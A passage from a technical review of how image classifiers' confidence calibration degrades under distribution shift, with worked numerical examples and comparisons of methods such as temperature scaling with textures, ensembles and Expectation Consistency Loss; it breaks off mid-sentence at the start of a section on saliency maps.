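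Suppose a disease appears in 50% of the training images but only 10% of the images in use, and nothing else changes. For an image that the network gives a calibrated disease probability of 0.8, the odds of disease were 4 to 1 at the training frequencies. The disease is now a fifth as common and its absence 1.8 times as common, so the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and the correct probability is 0.31. The network still outputs 0.8 for the same image. Correcting this requires only the old and new class frequencies.

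Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$, so the same image can get a different label. If a hospital's new grading rule counts borderline lesions as malignant, a network that calls them benign with confidence 0.9 goes from being right on most of them to being wrong on all of them.

In practice, the images in use often differ from the training images in several ways at once. In Roschewitz and colleagues' mammography test, almost only the equipment changes, with training images from one scanner and test images from five others. In their chest X-ray and retina tests, the scanner, patient population and disease prevalence all change. The retina images come from the United States, India and France, and the equipment ranges from high-quality scanners to mobile phone cameras.

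### How a new mix of images breaks calibration

Covariate shift can break calibration even if the network's accuracy on each type of image stays the same. For example, among images to which it gives confidence 0.9, a network might be right on 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the degraded ones, so its overall accuracy at that confidence falls as the share of degraded images rises.

| | Clear images | Degraded images | Accuracy | Confidence |
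|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% | 0.90 |
| New source | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75% | 0.90 |

At this confidence level, the network is calibrated on the original source but overconfident by 15 percentage points on the new one, although only the proportion of degraded images has changed.

The miscalibration comes from the grouping loss described earlier, which was already present in the original data. If the network had given a confidence of 0.95 to the clear images and 0.70 to the degraded ones, it would have been calibrated on any mix of the two. Its average confidence would then have fallen from 0.90 to 0.75 along with its accuracy.

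Dong and colleagues prove the general condition. For top-label calibration, let $a(x)$ be the chance that the prediction for image $x$ is right. Among images with confidence $c$, accuracy is the average of $a(x)$ over those images. Under covariate shift $a(x)$ stays fixed, so the relation between confidence and accuracy survives if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,a(x) \mid c\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,a(x) \mid c\,] \quad \text{at every confidence } c.$$

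In the table, the two sides of the condition are 0.90 and 0.75. The condition can hold even when the images change a great deal. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the inputs are single numbers centred on −0.5 in the old data and 0.5 in the new. Both the network's output and the true class probability depend only on the input's distance from zero, so the calibration error stays the same.

### Why a fitted temperature does not carry over

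Temperature scaling corrects the average error in confidence on the images used to fit it. Suppose the network in the table has two classes and gave all these images confidence 0.95 before scaling. The margin between its two logits is then log 19, or 2.94. The scaled margin must be log 9, or 2.20, to match the 90% accuracy on the original source, so the fitted temperature is 2.94/2.20 = 1.34. Accuracy on the new source is 75%, so the scaled margin there must be log 3, or 1.10, which requires a temperature of 2.68. The old temperature still gives confidence 0.90 on the new source, while the new one would make the network underconfident on the original source, with confidence 0.75 and accuracy 90%.

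A more flexible correction would not help here. Isotonic regression also gives images with equal confidence the same corrected confidence, so it cannot separate the clear images from the degraded ones. Fitting it on more images from the original source would only make the 90% figure more precise.

Lehmann and colleagues tested temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks, left their weights unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each. They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images and then added simulated clouds. At the third of five severity levels, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 24.1% to 25.1% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both groups already had an ECE below 4% on clean images,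 so fitting the temperature on those images corrected little and could not account for the effect of the clouds.

### Why networks stay confident on unfamiliar images

The training loss depends only on the training images, so it does not directly constrain a network's confidence on other images. That confidence depends on how the network's internal calculations happen to extend to new inputs, so the network may remain confident even when an image looks unlike anything in its training set.

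One influential account blames the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, write the logit of class $k$ as

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\,\cos\phi_k$$

Here $h$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ is the learned weight vector for class $k$, and $\phi_k$ is the angle between them. The predicted class depends mainly on the angles. The length $\|h\|$ multiplies every logit, so it acts like an inverse temperature that differs from image to image.

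Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1, and a clear photograph gives a feature vector of length 10 whose cosines with them are 0.5 and 0.3. The logits are 5 and 3, and the confidence is 0.88. Noise then turns the feature vector away from the first class, and the cosines become 0.4 and 0.3. The confidence is still 0.73 if the length stays at 10, but it would be 0.62 if the length also fell to 5.

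According to Tian and colleagues, training discourages such a fall. Longer feature vectors keep lowering the loss, as larger margins do, so the network learns to produce long vectors for all inputs. They tested a ResNet throughout its training on CIFAR-100, using clean images and images with added noise. The average cosines for the two sets diverged during training, but the average lengths stayed close. ECE rose most while the lengths were growing and the cosines hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since many quantities grow during training and would also correlate with ECE.

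Other measurements show that the length does respond to unfamiliar images. In Tian and colleagues' own tests, the feature length of an ordinary ResNet separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that familiar images consistently produce larger activations than unfamiliar ones. These results do not show that the length changes enough to keep confidence calibrated, because even a small change can separate the two groups. If all familiar images had vectors of the same length and all unfamiliar images had vectors 5% shorter, the length would separate the groups perfectly. In the example above, that change alone would lower the confidence of the clear photograph only from 0.88 to 0.87.

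A more serious difficulty is that unfamiliar images do not always have shorter vectors. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that earlier findings of shorter vectors came mostly from simple networks with very long training, and that the pattern does not generalize. In a large transformer they examined, the lengths varied strongly both between and within classes, so a short vector could mean either an unfamiliar image or a certain kind of familiar one. The account is therefore plausible for small ResNets on CIFAR but does not hold in general.

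Lehmann and colleagues looked at the whole feature vector instead of its length. They compared how each network arranges a set of images before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images scored about 0.82, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs scored about 0.61. Confident errors on images whose features had moved a lot made up 14% of test images for the first group and 6% for the second. When a representation barely changes, the classifier's confidence may not fall enough. However, one of the networks, Panopticon, had a similarly stable representation and was the least overconfident. The two groups also differed in architecture, size and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

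*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) seems to contradict all of this. It finds that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier trained on balanced classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability, so confidence should fall.

Both findings can be true, because confidence can fall and still be far too high. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, confidence fell much more slowly than accuracy. Average accuracy dropped from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so their figures imply that average confidence fell from at least 80% to about 70% or less.

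### From simulated corruption to natural shifts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made this problem widely known with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. They compared plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, several methods that learn a distribution over the weights instead of single values, and dropout, which averages the predictions from many runs with random parts of the network switched off.

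Every method's calibration tended to get worse as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles of ECE over all 80 corrupted versions of each test set, for four of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
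| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still gave better calibration than plain softmax. It helped on mildly corrupted images but did little on severely corrupted ones. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that improving calibration on in-distribution images does not usually improve it under shift. They also tested a network trained on handwritten digits on images from classes it had not been trained on, and most methods classified these images as digits with high confidence.

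Lehmann and colleagues tested the same conclusion by ranking their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and the third level of cloud, τ was 0.07. Between the third and fifth levels it was 0.72, so some networks are consistently better calibrated under cloud than others, but a test on clean images does not show which ones. Failure detection also got worse as the corruption grew. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain shrank to nothing.

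Simulated corruption is convenient because the true labels stay known, but natural shifts can affect calibration differently. Hekler and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The ECE of three older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points higher on this set than on the original test set. They also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The older networks were far more overconfident on these images, but selecting images for their errors lowers accuracy at every level of confidence. Results on ImageNet-A therefore don't show how much a typical change of camera or location would worsen calibration.

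Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on shifts between hospitals, scanners and regions. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. In five of the tasks, including those on chest X-rays, retina images and tissue slides, the methods with the lowest ECE on shifted images often had a higher ECE than other methods on in-distribution images. Choosing a method by its in-distribution ECE can therefore lead to worse calibration at a new hospital.

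### When shift leaves a network underconfident

Shift can also cause underconfidence. If a clinic replaces its old camera and every image is clear, the network in the mixture example is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 0.90. A rise in prevalence can also make positive predictions underconfident. If the share of patients with a disease rises from 50% to 80%, a calibrated disease probability of 0.8 should become 0.94.

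A network can also start out underconfident and remain so. The figures given earlier for ConvNeXt imply an average confidence of about 0.77 on ImageNet, where its accuracy is 86%. If a shift reduced its accuracy to 77% and left its confidence unchanged, the average gap between the two would disappear. Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in ConvNeXt and two other recent networks, whose ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2 while their accuracy dropped. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts.

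Such an improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. Temperature scaling removes one of them, underconfidence, by raising the network's confidence on all images, including those it now classifies less accurately. For EVA, a transformer, temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth. The apparent robustness also depended on training. After Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to skin lesion images, corruption raised ECE along with the error rate for all of them, including ConvNeXt.

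### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

A hospital with a new scanner can collect thousands of images long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. Suppose the network gives every image a confidence of 0.9. Its predictions might be right 90% of the time under the old grading rule but only 60% of the time under a new one. The images, logits and confidences are identical in both cases, so no calculation using only them can determine which accuracy is correct. Estimating calibration on a new source requires either labels from that source or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

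A few labels can be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 100 randomly chosen and labelled images, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 90%. Measuring how accuracy varies with confidence takes many more labels, for the reasons given earlier about ECE.

### Importance weighting

If only $p(x)$ has changed, labelled images from the old source can stand in for the missing ones. Let $g(x, y)$ be any quantity whose average on the new source is of interest, such as the log loss, or 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

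$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] = \sum_{x,y} g(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_{x,y} g(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,g\,]$$

with the weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums over $x$.) The average over new images equals a weighted average over old ones, in which images that have become more common count for more.

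In the mixture example, clear images go from 80% to 20% and get a weight of 0.25, while degraded images go from 20% to 80% and get a weight of 4. Among 100 labelled images from the original source, 76 of the 80 clear ones and 14 of the 20 degraded ones are right. The weighted number of correct predictions is 76 × 0.25 + 14 × 4 = 75, out of a total weight of 100, which gives the correct accuracy of 75% without a single new label. Minimising the weighted log loss gives a temperature suited to the new source:

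$$\mathcal{L}_w(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}$$

For the two-class network with an original confidence of 0.95, the result is the required 2.68. However, the weighting corrects only the average. The network now assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every image in the group, which is too low for the clear images and too high for the degraded ones.

The derivation requires $p(y \mid x)$ to be the same in both sources, so it fails under concept shift. It also requires every kind of image in the new source to occur in the old one, because otherwise computing the weight would require dividing by zero. Applying the result also requires knowing the weights. A common way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives image $x$ a probability $d(x)$ of being new, then $w(x)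 = d(x)/(1 - d(x))$. This formula depends on the value of $d(x)$, not just on how it ranks images, so the second classifier must also be calibrated.

Even with exact weights, a few images can dominate the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. It is about 31 in the mixture example, so the 100 labels are roughly as informative as 31 equally weighted ones. If degraded images instead made up only 1% of the old source but 80% of the new one, the single degraded image among the 100 would have a weight of 80. The estimated accuracy would be about 99% if the network got that image right and about 19% if it got it wrong.

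Most calibration methods for covariate shift rely on such weights, and Dong and colleagues cite this instability as a reason to look for alternatives. If the second classifier can recognise every image from a new scanner, $d(x)$ is close to 1 for all of them and their weights grow without limit. The old labelled images then carry almost no information about the network's accuracy on the new ones.

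## Which methods keep confidence calibrated under distribution shift?

Importance weighting fails when the new images look unlike the old ones, so a hospital with a new scanner needs another way to keep its network's confidence calibrated. Researchers who propose such methods often test them mainly on artificially corrupted photographs. Roschewitz and colleagues compared existing methods on natural shifts and proposed none of their own, so their study is the best place to start.

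### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Four of the tasks are the medical ones mentioned earlier, on mammograms, chest X-rays, retina images and tissue slides. In two others, Living17 and Entity30, the classes stay the same but the test images show subtypes absent from training, such as a new breed of a known animal. Of the last two, one uses test images from wildlife cameras in new places, and the other replaces photographs with paintings, sketches and clip art.

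For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained image encoders, or five for the medical tasks. They trained each of these with five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They then applied ten post-hoc corrections to the resulting 420 networks. They kept the strength of the smoothing and regularisation the same for all tasks, because someone preparing for an unknown shift could not tune it on the shifted images.

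### Fitting the temperature on unrelated images too

For a single network, the most effective change to the calibration step was also one of the simplest. It adds images that have nothing to do with the task to the labelled images used for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for all eight tasks. No class is correct for a texture, so they labelled each one with a probability of $1/K$ for every class. If $q_{i,k}(T)$ is the scaled probability of class $k$ for image $i$, the temperature then minimises

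$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{calibration}} \log q_{i,y_i}(T)\;-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{textures}}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_{j,k}(T)$$

The second sum is smallest when every class has the same probability, which would require an infinite temperature. The textures therefore raise the temperature, and the calibration images limit how far it rises.

The two-class network from the previous section gave every image a raw confidence of 0.95 and was right on 90% of those from the original source, so its fitted temperature was 1.34. Suppose we add 10 textures to 100 calibration images from that source, and the network gives the textures a confidence of 0.95 as well. The best single confidence for all 110 images is then (100 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5)/110, or 0.864, which raises the fitted temperature to 1.60.

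| Images used for the fit | Temperature | Confidence | Excess on original source (90% right) | Excess on new source (75% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration images only | 1.34 | 0.900 | 0 points | 15.0 points |
| With 10% textures | 1.60 | 0.864 | −3.6 points | 11.4 points |

The size of the effect depends on how confident the network is about the textures and on the number of classes. If the network's raw confidence on the textures were only 0.73, the fitted confidence would be 0.894, hardly lower than before. With 100 classes and equal logits for all the other classes, the textures would lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.82, because a uniform label then gives the winning class only 1%.

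The corrections fitted with textures gave the best calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score, even for medical scans, which look nothing like photographs of textures. Of these corrections, plain temperature scaling was the most consistent, but the choice of correction made no significant difference once textures were included. Hekler and colleagues, who added no images, similarly found that the gap between temperature scaling and more flexible corrections narrowed as the shift grew more severe.

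This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The significance tests treat each architecture-dataset pair as a separate observation, although results from six architectures tested on the same shift are not independent. The recommended number of textures, about 10% of the number of calibration images, came from comparing different amounts on the same eight tasks. The best amount varied between tasks, so 10% may work less well on a new one.

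### The cost on familiar images

Because every image gets the same temperature, the change that removes 3.6 points of overconfidence on the new source also adds 3.6 points of underconfidence on the original one, as the table shows. The textures contain no information about the coming shift. They lower confidence in general, which helps because most shifts leave networks overconfident, but would worsen calibration if a shift left the network underconfident.

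The trade-off mentioned in the previous section was clearest for the corrections fitted with textures, which had a substantially higher ECE than others on some in-distribution test sets. An older method, which adds noise to the calibration images so that they resemble shifted ones, has the same weakness. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, combined it with spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. For a 152-layer ResNet, adding noise reduced ECE from 19.6% to 8.0% on black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes, but raised it from 1.3% to 9.3% on the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, whose photographs differ little from those in the original ImageNet.

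A clinic that expects mostly familiar images may therefore do better with the ordinary temperature. If it is about to send its network to other hospitals, it has reason to accept some underconfidence on its own images.

### Changes to training

Without post-hoc correction, the networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were the best calibrated on shifted images. Among networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, and was more consistent than either technique alone. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was about half that of cross-entropy training.

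The advantage disappeared after post-hoc correction, as it had in the earlier tests of label smoothing, and no loss then consistently beat cross-entropy. On shifted images, the combined loss without correction did not differ significantly from correction with textures. The combined loss is therefore an alternative for people who cannot set aside a labelled calibration set, but it adds little for those who can.

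Pretraining brought a more lasting gain. Networks fine-tuned from encoders such as CLIP were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied afterward. Larger size does not explain this, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a vision transformer of the same size did better when it started from pretrained weights. Part of the improvement in Brier score comes from higher accuracy, but ECE fell too. It is less clear how much the test images differed from what the pretrained networks had been trained on. The enormous collections of web images used to train their encoders probably included sketches and clip art, so the task that replaces photographs with drawings may have been a real shift only for the networks trained from scratch.

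Temperature scaling with textures still improved calibration in networks that had been pretrained and then fine-tuned. It gave the best calibration, averaged over in-distribution and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

### Ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks. These were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction was applied, and ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results in the study. Fitting a temperature for each network and then averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than averaging first and fitting one temperature to the result. On images from the original source, however, averaging first was better in five tasks.

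Ensembles probably stay better calibrated under shift because averaging the predictions of calibrated networks tends to make them underconfident. Suppose three calibrated networks each have 80% accuracy and 80% average confidence on the original images. Their ensemble might have 83% accuracy and 76% average confidence, which is 7 points too low. On shifted images, where each network has 60% accuracy and 75% confidence, the networks disagree more, and the ensemble might have 64% accuracy and 68% confidence. It would then be overconfident by 4 points, compared with 15 for each network. Fitting a temperature after averaging would raise the ensemble's confidence on the original images to 83% and remove most of this benefit on shifted images.

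The same reasoning explains why textures helped single networks but often made calibration worse in ensembles. This happened on shifted mammograms, retina images and tissue slides, and even more so on in-distribution images. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble already lowers confidence, and textures lower it further. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling for each member of an ensemble, without textures.

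### A separate temperature for each image

Varying the temperature between images could avoid the trade-off that comes with a single temperature. In the mixture example, a temperature of 1 for clear images and 3.5 for degraded ones would calibrate the network on any mix of the two. However, it is difficult to recognise which images need the higher temperature.

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours among the training images at several layers of the network. It uses these distances to adjust the temperature, so an unusual image can get a lower confidence. The method can be added to most post-hoc corrections.

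Energy-based calibration, proposed by Kim and Kwon in 2024, uses only the logits. It computes the energy

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

which is strongly negative when some logit is large. The logits 8, 4 and 0 have an energy of −8.0, and the logits 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4. The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified images and textures together. The temperature for an image is

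$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary temperature and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two more fitted numbers. With positive $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, an energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature, and one typical of errors and textures raises it.

Kim and Kwon reported the best results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images when they combined energy-based calibration with density-aware calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues found much smaller benefits on natural shifts. Energy-based calibration did well, but temperature scaling with the same texture images did at least as well, so the benefit seems to come from the textures rather than the energy formula. Density-aware calibration brought substantial gains on mammograms but had little effect on chest X-rays, Living17 and Entity30. On tissue slides, it made two other calibration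 methods worse, including energy-based calibration.

This may be because the shifted images in Living17 and Entity30 are ordinary, sharp photographs of new subtypes. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested a 50-layer ResNet on the unseen subtypes of Living17. Its accuracy dropped from 89% to 57%, but its average confidence dropped only from 93% to 84%. When they corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence dropped by 19 points rather than 9. Energy and feature distance were only weak indicators of which images showed a new subtype. If a signal hardly changes on new subtypes, a temperature based on it cannot change much either.

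### Using unlabelled images from the new source

A hospital that has already collected scans from its new machine can use them before it has the diagnoses. Zou and colleagues do this with two corrections, one for easy data and one for hard data. They fit the first on the ordinary calibration set. For the second, they draw a subset with ten misclassified images for every correct one, an accuracy of about 9%. The weight of the first correction is

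$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration images}}$$

and the final logits are $\alpha$ times the logits from the easy correction plus $1-\alpha$ times those from the hard one. Suppose the easy correction divides logits by 1.2 and the hard one by 3. If average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, $\alpha$ is 0.75. The combined multiplier is 0.75/1.2 + 0.25/3 = 0.71, so the temperature is 1.41. If confidence has not fallen, $\alpha$ is 1 and the ordinary correction stays in place, which is how the method avoids a cost on familiar images.

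Zou and colleagues combined their method with each of three calibration corrections and tested it with a 152-layer ResNet on six shifted versions of ImageNet. It lowered ECE in 15 of the 18 cases. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 sketches, it lowered ECE from 15.8% to 10.4% with temperature scaling and from 19.6% to 6.9% with spline calibration. On the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, it lowered ECE with spline calibration from 45.4% to 31.1%, which is still very poor.

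The method uses average confidence to estimate how hard the new images are, and Su and colleagues' measurements show where that fails. For their ResNet, $\alpha$ would be 0.90 on the new subtypes of Living17 but about 0.80 on corrupted images with the same loss of accuracy, so the hard correction would get twice as much weight on the corrupted images.

### Expectation Consistency Loss

Dong and colleagues go further and retrain the network. Their condition, which the previous section introduced, requires that images with the same confidence have the same average chance of being classified correctly in both sources. The Expectation Consistency Loss measures how far a network is from meeting it:

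$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,\text{new}}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,a(x)\mid c\,]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,a(x)\mid c\,]\,\Bigr|$$

Here $a(x)$ is again the chance that the prediction for image $x$ is right, and the outer average runs over the confidences $c$ that occur on the new images. There are also versions for classwise and full-distribution calibration.

In the mixture example, images with confidence 0.90 have an average $a(x)$ of 0.90 in the old source and 0.75 in the new one, so the loss at that confidence is 0.15. Lowering all the confidences together would not help, because clear and degraded images would still share one value. The loss reaches zero if the network gives clear images one confidence and degraded images another. Training with this loss therefore pushes the network to give different confidences to images that it gets right at different rates. A loss of zero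 means only that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way in both sources, so the network must also be calibrated on the old source to be calibrated on the new one.

Dong and colleagues estimate the unknown $a(x)$ by adding a second output layer to the network and training it on the labelled old images to predict whether the network's classification is right. They then apply this layer to both old and new images, sort the images into soft confidence bins and compare the two averages in each bin. Training minimises this difference together with the cross-entropy, with a weight that keeps the two losses at a similar size. Small training batches would overestimate the difference on average, because noise increases its expected absolute value, so Dong and colleagues keep running estimates of the bin averages across batches.

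The method assumes that $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new grading rule or, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, a change in class frequencies. It needs no importance weights, but it still needs similar images in both sources, because the second output layer learns only from old images and uses the same features as the classifier. If that layer's estimates are too optimistic for images from a new scanner, the loss compares the wrong averages and may fall to zero while the network remains overconfident.

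The estimates were good enough to be useful in experiments on two benchmarks. The first, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Three of the styles served as the old source and the fourth as the new one. The second benchmark used ImageNet as the old source and ImageNet-Sketch as the new one. The table shows ECE on the new source, with the PACS figures averaged over four styles and three networks.

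| Method | PACS | Sketch: ResNet-152 | Sketch: DenseNet-161 | Sketch: ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.5% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 55.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.1% | 62.8% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| TransCal (importance weighting) | 15.4% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 32.7% |
| DRL (distributionally robust learning) | 9.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| PseudoCal (blended images) | 7.2% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
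| Expectation Consistency Loss | 5.7% | 14.6% | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| Calibration with labels from the new source | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

In each of the 15 settings, the new loss had the lowest ECE of all methods that used no labels from the new data, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points. Its lead over PseudoCal, which blends pairs of unlabelled new images to build an artificial calibration set, was often small. The lead was much larger when the shift was from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, where one network had an ECE of 52.4% with PseudoCal and 21.5% with the new loss.

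The ImageNet-Sketch results start from an unusually high ECE of 64.3%, which ordinary temperature scaling reduces only to 62.8%. On the same sketches, Zou and colleagues' ResNet-152 had an ECE of 24.6% before correction and 15.8% after temperature scaling, so the two groups evidently tested networks with very different confidences. Most of the fall from 64.3% to 14.6% would not have been possible with a less overconfident network, and the result therefore does not show that retraining beats Zou and colleagues' method, which needs much less computation. The last row of the table matters more in practice, because it shows that using labels from the new source worked better than any method without them.

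### Training without any images from the new source

Retraining for each new source is impossible if nobody knows in advance where the network will be used. Zhang and colleagues designed frequency-aware gradient rectification for that situation. They note that shifts mostly alter fine detail, such as noise and texture, which networks often use as a shortcut. Late in training, their method removes fine detail from a random 5% of the training images in each pass through the data. It divides each selected image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the weak fine patterns to zero, as strong JPEG compression does.

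On its own, this filtering makes the network underconfident on ordinary images. The second part of the method is meant to prevent that. At each training step, it computes two gradients, one for the main loss, $g_{\text{main}}$, and one for a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered training images, $g_{\text{cal}}$. If their dot product is negative, reducing the main loss would increase the calibration error, so the method removes the conflicting part:

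$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

With $g_{\text{main}} = (2, -1)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (0, 1)$, the result is $(2, 0)$. The step still lowers the main loss and, to a first approximation, does not change the calibration error. This guarantee applies only to small steps and the training images, so tests are needed to see whether it holds for new images.

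The table gives the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on clean test images and on corrupted ones, averaged over 15 types of corruption at five levels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.2% | 22.6% | 17.1% | 38.3% |
| Cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 1.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 14.1% |
| Filtering only | 11.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
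| Gradient correction only | 2.2% | 18.6% | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| Both | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 10.5% |

Filtering alone improves calibration on corrupted images but worsens it on clean ones, which is the usual trade-off. Adding the gradient correction removes most of the harm to clean-image calibration, so in this case at least, a network could improve under shift without becoming badly calibrated on clean images.

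On natural shifts, the advantage over simpler methods is smaller. For tissue slides from a new hospital, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.4% with the new method, compared with 12.2% for cross-entropy and 6.2% for cross-entropy with temperature scaling. But Mixup, an older technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 2.6%, and 2.1% with temperature scaling. On Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in a new visual style, ECE was 36.5% with cross-entropy and 20.4% with the new method. Temperature scaling reduced these figures to 15.1% and 13.9%, which removed most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues note the limited gains on this kind of shift.

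*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents another training method, which had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the advantage of Zhang and colleagues' method shrank so much on natural shifts that results on corrupted images alone are weak grounds for choosing a method for a hospital. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their method on textures with temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, so it is unclear which works better.

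### What each method needs

The choice of method depends largely on what is available before the network is deployed. The broadest evidence supports using a pretrained encoder, followed either by an ensemble whose members each have their own temperature or, for a single network, by temperature scaling with textures. If unlabelled images from the new source are available, the adaptive method of Zou and colleagues adds little overhead, though it has been tested less widely on natural shifts in medical images.

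| Method | Needs besides labelled images from the original source | Work for each new source |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling with textures | Unrelated images, about 10% of the calibration set | None |
| Label smoothing with entropy regularisation | Control over training | None |
| Pretrained encoder | Suitable pretrained weights | None |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | Several networks, all run on every image | None |
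| Density-aware calibration | Stored features of training images | None |
| Energy-based calibration | Unrelated images | None |
| Adaptive calibrator ensemble | Unlabelled images from the new source | Average the confidences |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | Unlabelled images from the new source and control over training | Retrain the network |
| Frequency-aware gradient rectification | Control over training and about 18% more training time | None |

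## How do saliency and feature-importance explanations interact with calibration?

An explanation method identifies which parts of an image a trained network's prediction depends on. It runs the network or computes derivatives through it without changing its weights. Computing an explanation therefore cannot change the network's calibration on ordinary images, because each image still gets the same logits. However, calibration can affect the explanation. Most methods calculate the explanation from the network's probabilities, so it can be misleading if those probabilities are wrong.

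### Saliency from gradients

The simplest saliency map shows how much the probability of the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. For class $c$, pixel $x_i$ and logits divided by a temperature $T$, that derivative is

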